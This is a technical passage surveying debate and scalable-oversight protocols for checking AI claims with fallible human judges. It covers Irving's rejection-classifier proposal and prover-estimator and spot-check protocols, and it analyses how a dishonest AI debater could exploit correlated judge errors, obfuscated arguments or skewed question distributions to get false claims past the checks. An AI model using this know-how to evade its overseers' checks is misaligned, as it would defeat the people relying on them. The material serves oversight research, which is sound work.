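A different kind of correlation could make the verifier's check in Theorem 6.2 unreliable. The proof assumes that all $r$ judgments are independent draws from the population whose answers Alice forecasts. Suppose instead that all raters in a given week receive the same briefing, and that each week's briefing typically shifts the share of yes answers up or down by about 0.4 percentage points. For a question with a true share of 75 per cent, this is a correlation of only about 0.0001 between raters, but the shift is more than twice the verifier's tolerance. An honest Alice who forecast the long-run share perfectly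 would lose about 70 per cent of the debates that Bob stopped at that question, so a dishonest Bob would have a strong incentive to stop there. Adding more raters from the same week would not help. Loosening the tolerance would, but it would also let Alice distort her forecasts further.

### Checks with a known chance of failure

Theorem 6.2 defines the right output by the raters' answers, so it has no term for how often they are mistaken about a fact. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes a separate term for human error. In its protocol, a human reviewer checks details of a claim defended by one language model, rather than judging a debate. The claim is true or false regardless of what the reviewer thinks. In the paper's running example, the model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every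 requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random and compares the relevant entries with the records.

Two numbers describe each check. The first, $q$, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random pick misses it 99 times in 100, so $q$ is 0.99. The second, $c$, is a lower limit on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the false claim through, so the chance of a false pass is at most

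$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. Every passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, and one failed check rejects the claim. If she tolerates a 5 per cent chance of accepting a false claim, she accepts once the score reaches 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most 5 per cent, whatever the model does. The chance that she accepts a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds needed, of the probabilities that the model answers adequately and that she checks correctly.

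For the schedule, with $c=0.9$, $\bar q$ is 0.991 and the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. Zhang and colleagues give the organiser a budget of 20 rounds. Even without that limit, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives 332 rounds is $0.9^{332}$, which is practically zero. In a debate, an honest Bob would point to the conflict and one check would be enough. Without him, the protocol needs checks that are much more likely to expose an error. In a well-known check for matrix multiplication, the reviewer multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. In an example with assumed figures for human reliability, five such checks limit false acceptance to 3.3 per cent, while a single full multiplication of the matrices by hand limits it to 6.2 per cent.

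A reviewer who carries out checks correctly only 40 per cent of the time would still give some protection against false claims here, although a majority vote of such judges would do worse than chance. If a correct check always exposes a false claim, $\bar q$ is 0.6 and six passes are enough. She would also reject most true claims, which are guaranteed only about a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving six rounds.

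The figures of 332 and five checks both come from multiplying probabilities across rounds, which normally requires the rounds to be independent. An earlier version of the protocol, from 2025, assumed independence. The 2026 version instead requires the reviewer's chance of executing the next check correctly to be at least $c$ whatever has happened so far, including mistakes she hasn't noticed. Her errors may then be correlated, and the product remains valid because each factor already accounts for what happened in earlier rounds.

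This condition is hard to meet. Suppose that one reviewer in ten misunderstands the rule about overlapping sessions and passes every conflict, while the other nine never make mistakes. On average, reviewers do each check correctly 90 per cent of the time. If five independent checks each had a 10 per cent chance of missing the conflict, a false claim would get through one time in 100,000. When one of these reviewers does all five checks, it gets through one time in ten. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply here, because a reviewer who misses one conflict has no chance of catching the next, so $c$ must be zero. Zhang and colleagues accept that a success rate averaged over participants, rounds or tasks is therefore no evidence for $c$. The limit must also hold against a model that answers accurately but lays out its answers in a way that makes the check harder.

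The protocol tolerates correlated mistakes only by assuming that there is no check that a reviewer reliably gets wrong. That is plausible for comparing two times on a timetable, but much less so for spotting a methodological flaw. Zhang and colleagues have not measured $c$ with people. Their simulations use a second language model as the reviewer, without the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, one such reviewer accepted 134 of 417 wrong first answers unchanged (32%) and 24 of 96 right ones (25%). This result doesn't measure human reliability, but it shows that a reviewer given questions too hard for it accepted false claims at a rate at least as high as true ones.

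### Oracles that are wrong on some questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that Theorem 6.2 only "partially addresses" the fallibility of judges. They expect the oracle to be flawed in practice, partly because developers usually train a reward model on a limited sample of human ratings and then use its answers in place of people's. They leave open whether debate still works when the oracle answers some queries incorrectly, and they pose two versions of this question. In the first, the errors may fall on any subset of queries of limited size. In the second, the subset is random, but the answers on it can be wrong in any way.

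The difference between random and worst-case errors matters when a plan has some redundancy. If $M$ reaches the same conclusion by three separate routes and takes the majority, random errors will seldom spoil two routes at once, but very few errors can spoil two if they fall in the worst places. Random errors are no easier to handle in the program with 1,000 functions, because a dishonest Bob can find the misjudged functions wherever they are.

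Later work on debate has mostly set random error aside. The oracle gives one fixed answer to each question in both *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) and the 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues. There have been more direct attempts to answer the question about wrong subsets, including the single-prover results in *How to Avoid Debate* and a 2025 proposal by UK AISI to let Bob overrule a limited share of the judge's answers.

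## A proposal for wrong answers in unknown places

The Lipschitz condition gives no useful protection if people are confidently wrong about even one question. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in May 2025, Irving allows for people being completely wrong about some questions, provided that those questions are rare. Nobody has to know which ones they are. The post is a short sketch without proofs. Irving wrote it because both UK AISI's safety case for debate and a research agenda from the AI company Anthropic identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

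### An assumption about human error

Irving writes the human judge as a function

$$H: X \to \Delta Y,$$

where $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ is the set of possible answers, and $\Delta Y$ is the set of probability distributions over those answers. This is the random oracle of Theorem 6.2, except that its answers need not be yes or no.

The usual theory relies on $M$ to overcome both noise and bias, so that $M(H)$, the plan carried out in full with these judges, gives a safe answer. Irving considers this a demanding requirement. He thinks a developer is more likely to start with a plan $N$ that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with real people. The developer then needs an assumption $G$ about human error and a method that is safe whenever $G$ holds. That method could be a new debate protocol or a way of turning $N$ into a more robust plan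 for the old protocol. In a separate comment, Irving describes the first option as shifting some of the load from the computation to the protocol.

His candidate for $G$ is that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[H \text{ is wrong on } x] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions that determines how much each question counts. The post doesn't define "wrong" when people disagree on a question. A natural reading is that the most common answer is wrong, so asking more people would not help.

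Unlike the Lipschitz condition, $G$ limits how many answers are wrong but not how wrong each one is. It covers only errors in unknown places. If a developer knows that people misjudge a certain kind of question, Irving hopes to handle it by other means. He also wants $G$ to be plausible in advance, testable by experiment and useful in proofs, so choosing it is partly a job for cognitive scientists.

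### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving's protocol gives Bob a limited power to change the judge's answers:

1. Bob chooses a classifier $R$, which marks every possible question with 1 (reject) or 0 (accept).
2. If the debate puts a question $x$ to the judge and $R(x)=1$, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
3. $R$ may reject only a small share of questions: $\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[R(x)=1] \le \varepsilon$.

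Bob has to commit himself through a classifier because a debate may put only one leaf claim to the judge. If he could wait until then to decide whether to overrule her, he would do so in every debate he was losing, and could claim each time to have changed only one answer out of a vast number.

According to Irving, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors. If her claim is false but people's mistakes would lead $M$ to accept it, the questions people get wrong make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, by assumption $G$. An honest Bob can therefore reject exactly those questions and supply the correct answers. $M$ then runs on correct answers and rejects the claim.

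A dishonest Bob can also overrule answers that people got right. The judge can't tell this from an honest correction, because in both cases she sees only that Bob has overruled her. Alice therefore wins only if $M$ still accepts her claim after Bob makes the most damaging changes the limit allows.

A true claim may have to survive even more than this, because people may already be wrong on an $\varepsilon$-fraction of questions and Bob can spoil another $\varepsilon$-fraction. To be sure of winning whatever the errors are, Alice needs an argument that would hold even if someone changed a $2\varepsilon$-fraction of the correct answers. If Alice wins and $G$ holds, her claim is true by the standard of $M$ with correct answers, but if Bob wins, the claim may be false or may be true with too little support.

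### A million questions

Suppose $\mu$ gives equal weight to one million questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 per cent. People may then be wrong about up to 1,000 questions, and Bob may rewrite up to 1,000 answers. Either set can be concentrated on one topic. If 800 of the million questions concern caffeine and learning, Bob can rewrite all 800 answers and another 200 elsewhere.

Alice's meta-analysis fails here even if she found 40 excellent studies that all point the same way and people judged every one correctly. Bob changes all 40 judgments to "clearly flawed", which leaves her with nothing to pool. Another 40 studies would not help. The claim that the program with 1,000 functions has no bugs is even easier to defeat, since Bob needs to change only one answer.

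In this example, Bob can control every judgment behind any conclusion that depends on 1,000 questions or fewer. A majority vote over 2,001 questions would survive if people answered yes to all of them, because 1,001 answers would still be yes after his changes. Evidence from several topics also helps if there is enough of it. Suppose each line of evidence is a majority vote over 1,000 judgments, of which 900 favour Alice. Bob has to change 400 to remove her majority, so he can overturn two lines but not three. Alice loses if her conclusion needs two lines out of three and wins if it needs three out of five.

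Irving's rule is this demanding because real errors can cluster in the same way. In a separate comment, Irving observes that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes. If judges tend to believe that new schemes work, they will make mistakes on one narrow topic and all err in the same direction. An honest Bob could correct these mistakes only if he were free to overrule the judge on the whole topic.

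### Which questions should count

Irving calls the protocol misleading as stated, because the limit on Bob is undefined until someone chooses the distribution $\mu$. This could be the natural distribution of ordinary questions or the induced distribution of leaf claims, and he expects the two to be very different.

If trained debaters draw all their leaf claims from the 1,000 ordinary questions that people get wrong, people will be wrong at every leaf, even though assumption $G$ holds for the natural distribution. This is why Irving writes that being right most of the time on ordinary questions "doesn't get you to safety".

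How much the rejection rule helps depends on which distribution limits Bob. If his limit is also measured on the natural distribution, an honest Bob with unlimited computing power can reject all 1,000 misjudged questions, and a false claim still loses whichever questions the debaters concentrate on. But Bob can also reject every question that nobody ordinarily asks, because these have almost no weight in the natural distribution and don't use up his allowance. Research on a new subject consists largely of such questions, and an honest Alice could never establish anything that depended on them.

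Suppose instead that the limit applies to the induced distribution, but the evidence for $G$ comes from tests on ordinary questions. Bob can then overrule the judge on only 0.1 per cent of leaf claims, even if she is wrong about every leaf claim. False claims could therefore win, and the tests would not have revealed her errors.

Using the induced distribution for both purposes avoids this mismatch. Irving also points out that a developer can always find the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording their leaf claims, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown. But recording the claims doesn't show whether people judge them correctly. Irving says that $G$ remains an assumption whichever distribution is used.

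The induced distribution also changes during training. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 leaf claims halfway through and finds that people misjudge ten of them, or 0.1 per cent. If those ten helped dishonest debaters to win, further training will make leaf claims like them more common. By the end they might make up 20 per cent of all leaf claims, and a Bob limited to correcting 0.1 per cent of all leaf claims could correct only one in 200 of them. Raising his limit would change how both debaters play, which would change the distribution again. The developer would have to repeat the measurement until the debaters' behaviour settled.

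Even if the induced distribution is stable, Bob can still concentrate his rejections on one subject, because the distribution averages over debates on every subject. If fewer than one leaf claim in 1,000 comes from a debate about caffeine, Bob can reject all of those claims as long as he knows that the debate is about caffeine.

### A saved copy of Bob

If a developer knows $\mu$ and trusts people on all but an $\varepsilon$-fraction of it, the rejection rule defines a precise computation, and a debate could in principle decide its outcome. But Bob would have to write out a full classifier as his first move, with an entry for every possible question. For questions 100 bits long, that is $2^{100}$ entries, which is too many to write out in a debate.

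Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. The developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and uses him as the classifier:

1. The debate starts with a question, and the developer saves Bob's state as Cliff.
2. Whenever someone needs to know whether the classifier rejects a question $y$, they restore Cliff from the saved state and ask him. He remembers nothing from earlier restorations.
3. The developer checks that Cliff doesn't reject too often by drawing questions from $\mu$ and asking him about each.
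4. Alice and Bob hold their debate. If it reaches a question that Cliff rejects, Bob sets the answer.

Restoring Cliff each time prevents him from adapting. He can't notice that he has already rejected 1,000 questions, or reject a leaf claim because the debate has turned against Bob. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this kind of resetting for a protocol with one AI system and no Bob. In the proof, the saved state determines the system's reply to every question. A system that the verifier resets before each question can therefore do no better than one that wrote down all its replies in advance, although nobody ever produces the list. The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes in storage that the verifier doesn't reset, so Cliff would also need to have no such storage.

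The check in step 3 needs many questions but no human judgments. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 per cent, a Cliff who uses his full allowance rejects about 100 out of 100,000 sampled questions, and one who rejects twice as often as allowed rejects about 200. A cutoff of 130 rejections would almost always distinguish them. The check depends on how well the developer can sample from $\mu$. If $\mu$ is the natural distribution and leaf claims look unlike ordinary questions, Cliff can pass by accepting everything that looks ordinary and rejecting everything that looks like a leaf claim.

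Alice and Bob both continue from the point where the developer saved Cliff, so Irving assumes that they know what Cliff will do. Alice can therefore choose an argument that avoids the questions Cliff rejects. Suppose her claim has 1,001 separate proofs, each resting on a different question, and Bob may rewrite 1,000 answers. He can spoil any particular proof, but at least one will be left. Alice needs some argument to survive whichever answers Bob rewrites, but it can be a different argument for each set of answers he chooses.

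### Doubts about efficiency

The equilibrium Irving describes assumes unlimited computing power. He is less sure what happens when the debaters have realistic limits, for instance if they can run only small circuits. Bob could then reject a set of questions only if the set has a short description. "Every question about self-reported caffeine intake" is such a set, but 1,000 unrelated questions may not be. If people's errors were scattered like that, an honest Bob could not correct them all, but a limited Alice might be unable to find them either. Irving's intuition is that "something meaningful can still be said", though he isn't confident of it.

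Cliff also has to be ready to classify any question that might come up in the debate, and Irving worries that this could require Cliff to work out a great deal in advance. Guan and colleagues avoid a similar burden because their honest prover can compute each reply when the verifier asks for it. Cliff could also wait to be asked, but each reply uses up part of a shared allowance, so to decide whether a question about one caffeine study is worth rejecting, he may have to consider every other question he might want to reject.

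Irving suggests that Cliff might be built up gradually as the debate moves down the tree of arguments, but he doesn't know how. The obvious method, dividing the allowance among the branches, is difficult because the same question can occur in more than one. Suppose there are two branches and Bob can reject 0.05 per cent of questions in each, and both contain the question of whether a certain study assigned its students at random. If Bob decided separately in each branch, he might reject the question in one and accept it in the other, although the rule requires a single classifier for the whole tree. If he had to make the same decision in both, the branches would no longer be separate, and the allowance could not be divided between them in a simple way.

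The post mentions work then in progress that would add limits on computing power to recursive debates, in which each claim breaks down into smaller ones. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues appeared a month later and sets such limits, but it treats human judgment as a fixed black box. AISI's list of research problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, cites Irving's post and includes the question of whether a version of that protocol could let the estimator, who plays a role similar to Bob's, block questions that exploit systematic human bias. The open problems in Buhl and colleagues' safety case had also included protocols that let debaters block questions.

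### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment under the post, Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, asked how anyone would choose $\varepsilon$. Irving wants assumptions that experiments can verify, but measuring an error rate requires comparing people's answers with correct ones. Dai pointed out that developers would have no source of correct answers for many of the questions they would ask people.

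Irving replied that a developer can sometimes get more accurate answers from teams with more expertise and more time. If the developer also knows $\mu$, which Irving concedes is hard, comparing ordinary answers with these more accurate ones gives some information about $\varepsilon$. The number of questions needed is manageable. If 3,000 questions drawn at random from $\mu$ revealed no errors, the developer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below about 0.1 per cent.

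This comparison measures how often ordinary raters disagree with the expert teams, which is the error rate only if the teams are right. Suppose the two groups disagree on 0.1 per cent of questions and make the same mistake on another 0.5 per cent. The developer would estimate $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 per cent when the true figure is 0.6 per cent, and Bob's allowance would cover only a sixth of the errors. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry, since AISI describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated across time and across judges.

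It is also uncertain whether extra effort makes people more accurate at this task. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a companion list of research problems, asks whether pooling several raters' answers or letting them discuss a question first would improve training. It also asks whether more time for reflection helps or hurts, since slower raters produce less training data. The list assumes that each AI output has a true quality that someone could know in theory, even if it isn't immediately clear. Dai's objection is hardest to answer for questions where that assumption is doubtful, or where no practical amount of extra effort would reveal the truth.

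Irving's other suggestion needs no ground truth. A developer could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on the intended work, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives an honest Bob more room to correct the judge but also makes it harder for Alice to establish anything. This procedure finds roughly the most protection a developer can have while still getting useful work from the system. Irving admits the option "isn't amazing" but expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way.

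The resulting value depends on how much redundancy the work contains, not on how often people are wrong. If progress stalls at 0.5 per cent, the developer might settle on 0.4 per cent. If people are wrong on 1 per cent of questions, Bob can then correct fewer than half of their errors. The system would keep producing research, and nothing in its output would show that $G$ had failed.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter, thought the theory needed a much richer account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, ill, rushed or under stress, and their accuracy also depends on their skills and how hard the task is for them. Some of these causes produce mostly random mistakes, but manipulation, such as flattery, can produce mistakes in a direction someone else has chosen.

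Manipulation is an especially difficult problem for Irving's model, in which $H(x)$ depends only on the question $x$. If a debater's wording can mislead the judge, the wording has to count as part of the question. This makes the number of possible questions far larger, and ordinary experience covers hardly any of them. RogerDearnaley suggests having AI systems study the errors in human feedback. He notes that this works only if the systems are already aligned well enough to do the research properly, and he thinks debate might help people test whether they are.

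### The halting oracle

Dai also asked what kinds of questions have arguments that survive an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors, and gave an analogy suggesting there are few. In it, a halting oracle replaces the human judge. The oracle is an imaginary black box that always correctly reports whether a program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a program $T$ stops, and $\mu$ gives equal weight to all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs have any bearing on $T$, so Bob can reject all of those. Alice can then win only if she can prove the answer without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it.

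The million-question example suggests that the problem is general. Bob can rewrite the answers to a fixed share of all possible questions, so the number he can rewrite grows with the number of questions in $\mu$, while the number of questions that bear on any one argument stays about the same. He can rewrite 1,000 answers out of a million, or a million out of a billion. If $\mu$ is broad enough, he can overrule the judge on everything relevant to almost any claim.

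Dai assumed that Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question under debate, and asked whether this was right. It is right in the version with Cliff, because the debate starts with the question and the developer saves Bob's state afterwards. If Bob had to choose before seeing the question, he would find it much harder to sabotage a true claim. He could still ruin one topic in the million-question example, but he would have to guess which one. An honest Bob with unlimited computing power would be no worse off, since the set of questions that people get wrong is the same whatever the debate is about. But a realistic Bob would have to know people's errors on every subject in advance, which makes Irving's worry about Cliff more serious.

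Another way to limit Bob is to count errors only among the questions used in the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* and the paper by Guan and colleagues define robustness this way for protocols with a single AI system, and Li and colleagues treat it as a special case of their condition. If a computation uses 10,000 questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 per cent, its conclusion must hold even if ten answers are wrong, however many other questions exist. Using this count in Irving's rule would stop Bob from rejecting everything relevant to $T$. But assumption $G$ would then have to hold for each computation separately, which a test of people's accuracy on ordinary questions could not establish.

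## Arguments that survive a few wrong leaves

Several recent theorems about debate apply only to robust arguments, whose conclusions stay the same when a small share of their leaf judgments changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced this restriction in 2025 to deal with false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, rather than to deal with judge error.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

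The standard example of such an argument comes from Barnes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick calculation called the Miller-Rabin test to learn that the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. RSA encryption relies on this difficulty. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can only guess which. If he guesses badly, the debate moves into a range without factors, and everything Alice says from then on is true.

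The 2023 protocols avoid these obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain why every part of the code works. Prover-estimator debate lets her go on splitting claims, and it no longer requires Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how their truth values go together.
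3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's next estimate.

Alice is rewarded in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low. Suppose that one of her ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way again, he is off by about one point in the next round, and she earns almost nothing.

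A dishonest Bob can use the same vagueness against a true claim. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all ten. Bob says that exactly one is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is again off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim, but his estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called $\rho$-stability. Take any way of introducing errors, however coordinated, in which each answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A step of the argument is $\rho$-stable if

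$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has a $\rho$ of 10. If the conclusion is instead that a majority of studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do, someone has to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority. If they pick that quarter at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being overturned, and the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4.

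The first version of the paper put the limit on the conditional probability that an answer is wrong given the other answers, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

The theorem needs stability only so that an honest Alice can win. A false claim loses on average even if the argument for it is unstable. A true claim with no stable argument loses too, because the protocol can't distinguish the two cases.

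The human judgment in the last round has the highest stakes because the rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. Bob can tell a consistent lie for many rounds, and an honest Alice may lose a little in each until the judge's answer exposes him, so the last reward has to be large enough to make up for her losses. With $\rho=4$ and a depth of five, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, or 1/4,096, while a single leaf judgment can change her payoff by up to 1. If the judge gets 1 per cent of these leaf claims wrong, her average payoff can shift by as much as 0.01, about 40 times the guaranteed amount.

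### A limit on sensitivity

Li and colleagues cover the same class of arguments with a simpler protocol, in which Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities. All parties agree in advance how subclaims combine into a conclusion, for instance by majority. They also fix a sensitivity limit $\rho$ and a depth $d$. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into $q$ subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim she is defending, or she loses.
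2. Bob calculates how easily a few wrong answers could flip the conclusion. If the result is above $\rho$, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation.
4. They repeat these steps on that subclaim. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the leaf claim they have reached. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

The quantity in step 2 is the fractional block sensitivity of the conclusion, given Alice's answers. A sensitive block $B$ is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the overall total as small as possible:

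$$\mathrm{fbs}=\min \sum_{i=1}^{q} t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

In step 3 he picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that a statistical assumption is justified, which counts as true if a majority of the papers in a field are correct and support the assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice names 66 as supporting it. Seventeen of those would have to be wrong for her to lose the majority. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. With many papers and exactly two thirds in favour, it is about 4.

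If Alice names only 50 of the 99, a single wrong answer changes the conclusion, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. A conclusion that needs all $n$ subclaims has a sensitivity of $n$, so the bug-free program with 1,000 functions has a sensitivity of 1,000. If Alice says that several subclaims are true and any one of them would be enough, the conclusion changes only if all of them are reversed, so the sensitivity is 1.

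Bob has to understand only the structure of the argument, not which subclaim is false. If the conclusion is false, the answers Alice got wrong form a sensitive block. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most $\rho$, so Bob's random pick lands on a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the example, at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support the assumption, and he picks one of them at least 26 per cent of the time. After $d$ rounds,

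$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses}] \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

This holds for every question and against any strategy Alice uses. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's guarantee holds on average over many questions, and his winning strategy depends on Alice's.

The limit also rules out Alice's argument about factors when she uses ten ranges, because her claim then has a sensitivity of 10, which exceeds a limit of 4. She could stay within the limit by using two ranges at a time, but dividing the possible factors of a 1,000-bit number down to single candidates would then take about 1,000 rounds, more than the fixed depth allows.

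### The price of random sampling

With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, the bound guarantees only a 1 in 1,024 chance that a lie loses a given run. A developer who wants to catch the lie with 95 per cent probability has to run the debate 3,067 times. This is still far less work than checking every leaf of the full tree, which has about 9.5 billion leaves if each claim splits into 99 subclaims.

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. They consider a tree of claims in which every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and all leaf claims are different. The checker gets the whole tree and an honest Bob, and can ask the oracle $m$ questions. For any such checker, there is a second oracle that reverses the conclusion, but the checker notices the difference with probability at most $m\rho^{-d}$. To be right 95 per cent of the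 time with either oracle, the checker needs at least $0.9\,\rho^d$ questions, or 922 in the example.

This count includes Bob's own questions to the oracle. If he consulted his model of human judgment at every leaf, he could name a false one, and a person would have to judge only that leaf. But Bob would have to examine all 9.5 billion leaves.

### Checking without an opponent

*How to Avoid Debate* uses robustness to remove Bob from the protocol. Suppose that the plan $M$ asks the oracle $\ell$ questions. It is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most $\varepsilon\ell$ of the answers change. A changed answer may lead $M$ to ask different questions later on, and these count against the limit only if their own answers are wrong. The protocol that needs the fewest judgments works like this:

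1. Alice carries out $M$ and records every question and answer.
2. She sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which stops her from changing it later.
3. She proves that $M$ accepts if the recorded answers are the oracle's. This part involves no human judgment, so standard cryptographic methods can prove it without the verifier reading the record.
4. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, has Alice reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. A single mismatch leads to rejection.

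If her claim is false, more than an $\varepsilon$-fraction of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that all $2/\varepsilon$ spot checks miss the wrong answers is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}$, which is below 14 per cent. For $\varepsilon=1$ per cent, the verifier needs 200 human judgments, whether $M$ makes ten thousand queries or ten million.

The same paper gives a protocol that queries the oracle only once, for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. Like Shamir's proof, the protocol relies on random points that mean nothing to a person, so it suits databases better than human judges.

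Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with resets like those that keep Cliff from adapting, so the AI system can't adjust one answer to fit the others. About $1.8/\varepsilon$ spot checks limit the chance of accepting a false claim to one third, even if the system has unlimited computing power, and repetition lowers that chance further.

Uniform spot checks are a simple case of Bob's weighted sampling. If correcting the wrong answers would overturn a two-thirds majority, at least a sixth of all the answers are wrong, so a uniform check has at least a one in six chance of finding one. Bob samples only the answers that favour the conclusion, which raises the chance to at least one in four. Li and colleagues point out that an $\varepsilon$-robust plan has a sensitivity of at most roughly $1/\varepsilon$.

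Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits. Their oracle is an image classifier modelled on the judge in the 2018 debate experiment, with the same 59.4 per cent accuracy on random six-pixel views. The plan runs the classifier on many random views of one image and accepts a digit if more than half of the views get that label. For 50 test images, they varied the number of views from 256 to about 67 million. The verifier's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. With the most views, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the plan directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

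The test shows that the protocol runs and that the number of judgments it needs doesn't grow with the computation. It doesn't show that real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues chose images on which the plan was robust to changes in at least an eighth of its answers, and they drew the views at random instead of letting an adversary pick them. They also note that, for a plain majority vote, a verifier could estimate the result without a prover from about as many random views. The protocol becomes useful when the plan processes the answers further or uses them to determine later questions.

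### How much error the conclusion can absorb

An $\varepsilon$-robust plan leads to the same conclusion as it would with perfect judges if people answer at most an $\varepsilon$-fraction of its questions wrongly. As in Irving's proposal, this holds even if nobody knows which answers are wrong and all the errors favour one side.

Judge errors use up the margin that spot checks rely on. Suppose a plan with a fixed list of questions would survive changes to 5 per cent of the correct answers, and human judges are wrong on 4 per cent. A liar may then need to falsify little more than another 1 per cent of the judges' answers to change the result, so the verifier has to make 200 spot checks instead of 40. If the judges are wrong on the full 5 per cent, no margin remains and spot checks no longer work.

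Deeper arguments also have a smaller margin for error. In a five-level argument with a two-thirds majority at every level, a liar has to flip about a sixth of the subclaims at the top, then a sixth of the subclaims under each of those, and so on down to the leaves. Flipping about $(1/6)^5$ of the leaves, or one in 7,776, is therefore enough. Every step of this argument has a sensitivity of only 4, but a judge who is right on 99.9 per cent of the leaves could still lead it to a false conclusion if her errors fell in the worst places. Scattered errors would do far less harm, because each step would have too few of them to overturn its majority.

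Each judge error helps a lying Alice only slightly. Suppose that only 49 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and she names those 49 and 17 others. If the judge would wrongly accept five of the 17, checking one of her named papers at random exposes her 18 per cent of the time instead of 26 per cent. She is certain to escape exposure only if the judge would accept all 17.

### False alarms

The leaf check itself does not tolerate judge error. The last step in Li and colleagues' proof that an honest Alice always wins is that the oracle agrees with her at the leaf. If the judge wrongly rejects her correct answer there, she loses that run, however robust her argument is.

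If $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, as before, and the judge errs at random on 2 per cent of leaf claims, an honest Alice loses about 20 of every 1,024 runs because of these errors. The theorem guarantees only that a liar loses at least one run in 1,024 because of her lie. False alarms can therefore outnumber guaranteed catches by about 20 to 1. Many liars would lose far more often than the guaranteed minimum, but the most careful ones may not.

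Over the 3,067 runs needed for 95 per cent confidence, an honest Alice would lose about 61. If one loss is enough to reject her claim, it will almost certainly be rejected. The developer could instead compare how often she loses with the judge's known error rate. An honest Alice would lose 2.00 per cent of runs and the most careful liar about 2.09 per cent. Telling them apart with 95 per cent reliability would take roughly 250,000 runs, and the developer would have to know the judge's error rate to well within a tenth of a percentage point.

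The single-prover protocols have the same problem, because their verifiers also reject after one mismatch. At a 2 per cent random error rate, an honest prover passes about 22 per cent of the time with 76 spot checks and less than 2 per cent of the time with 200.

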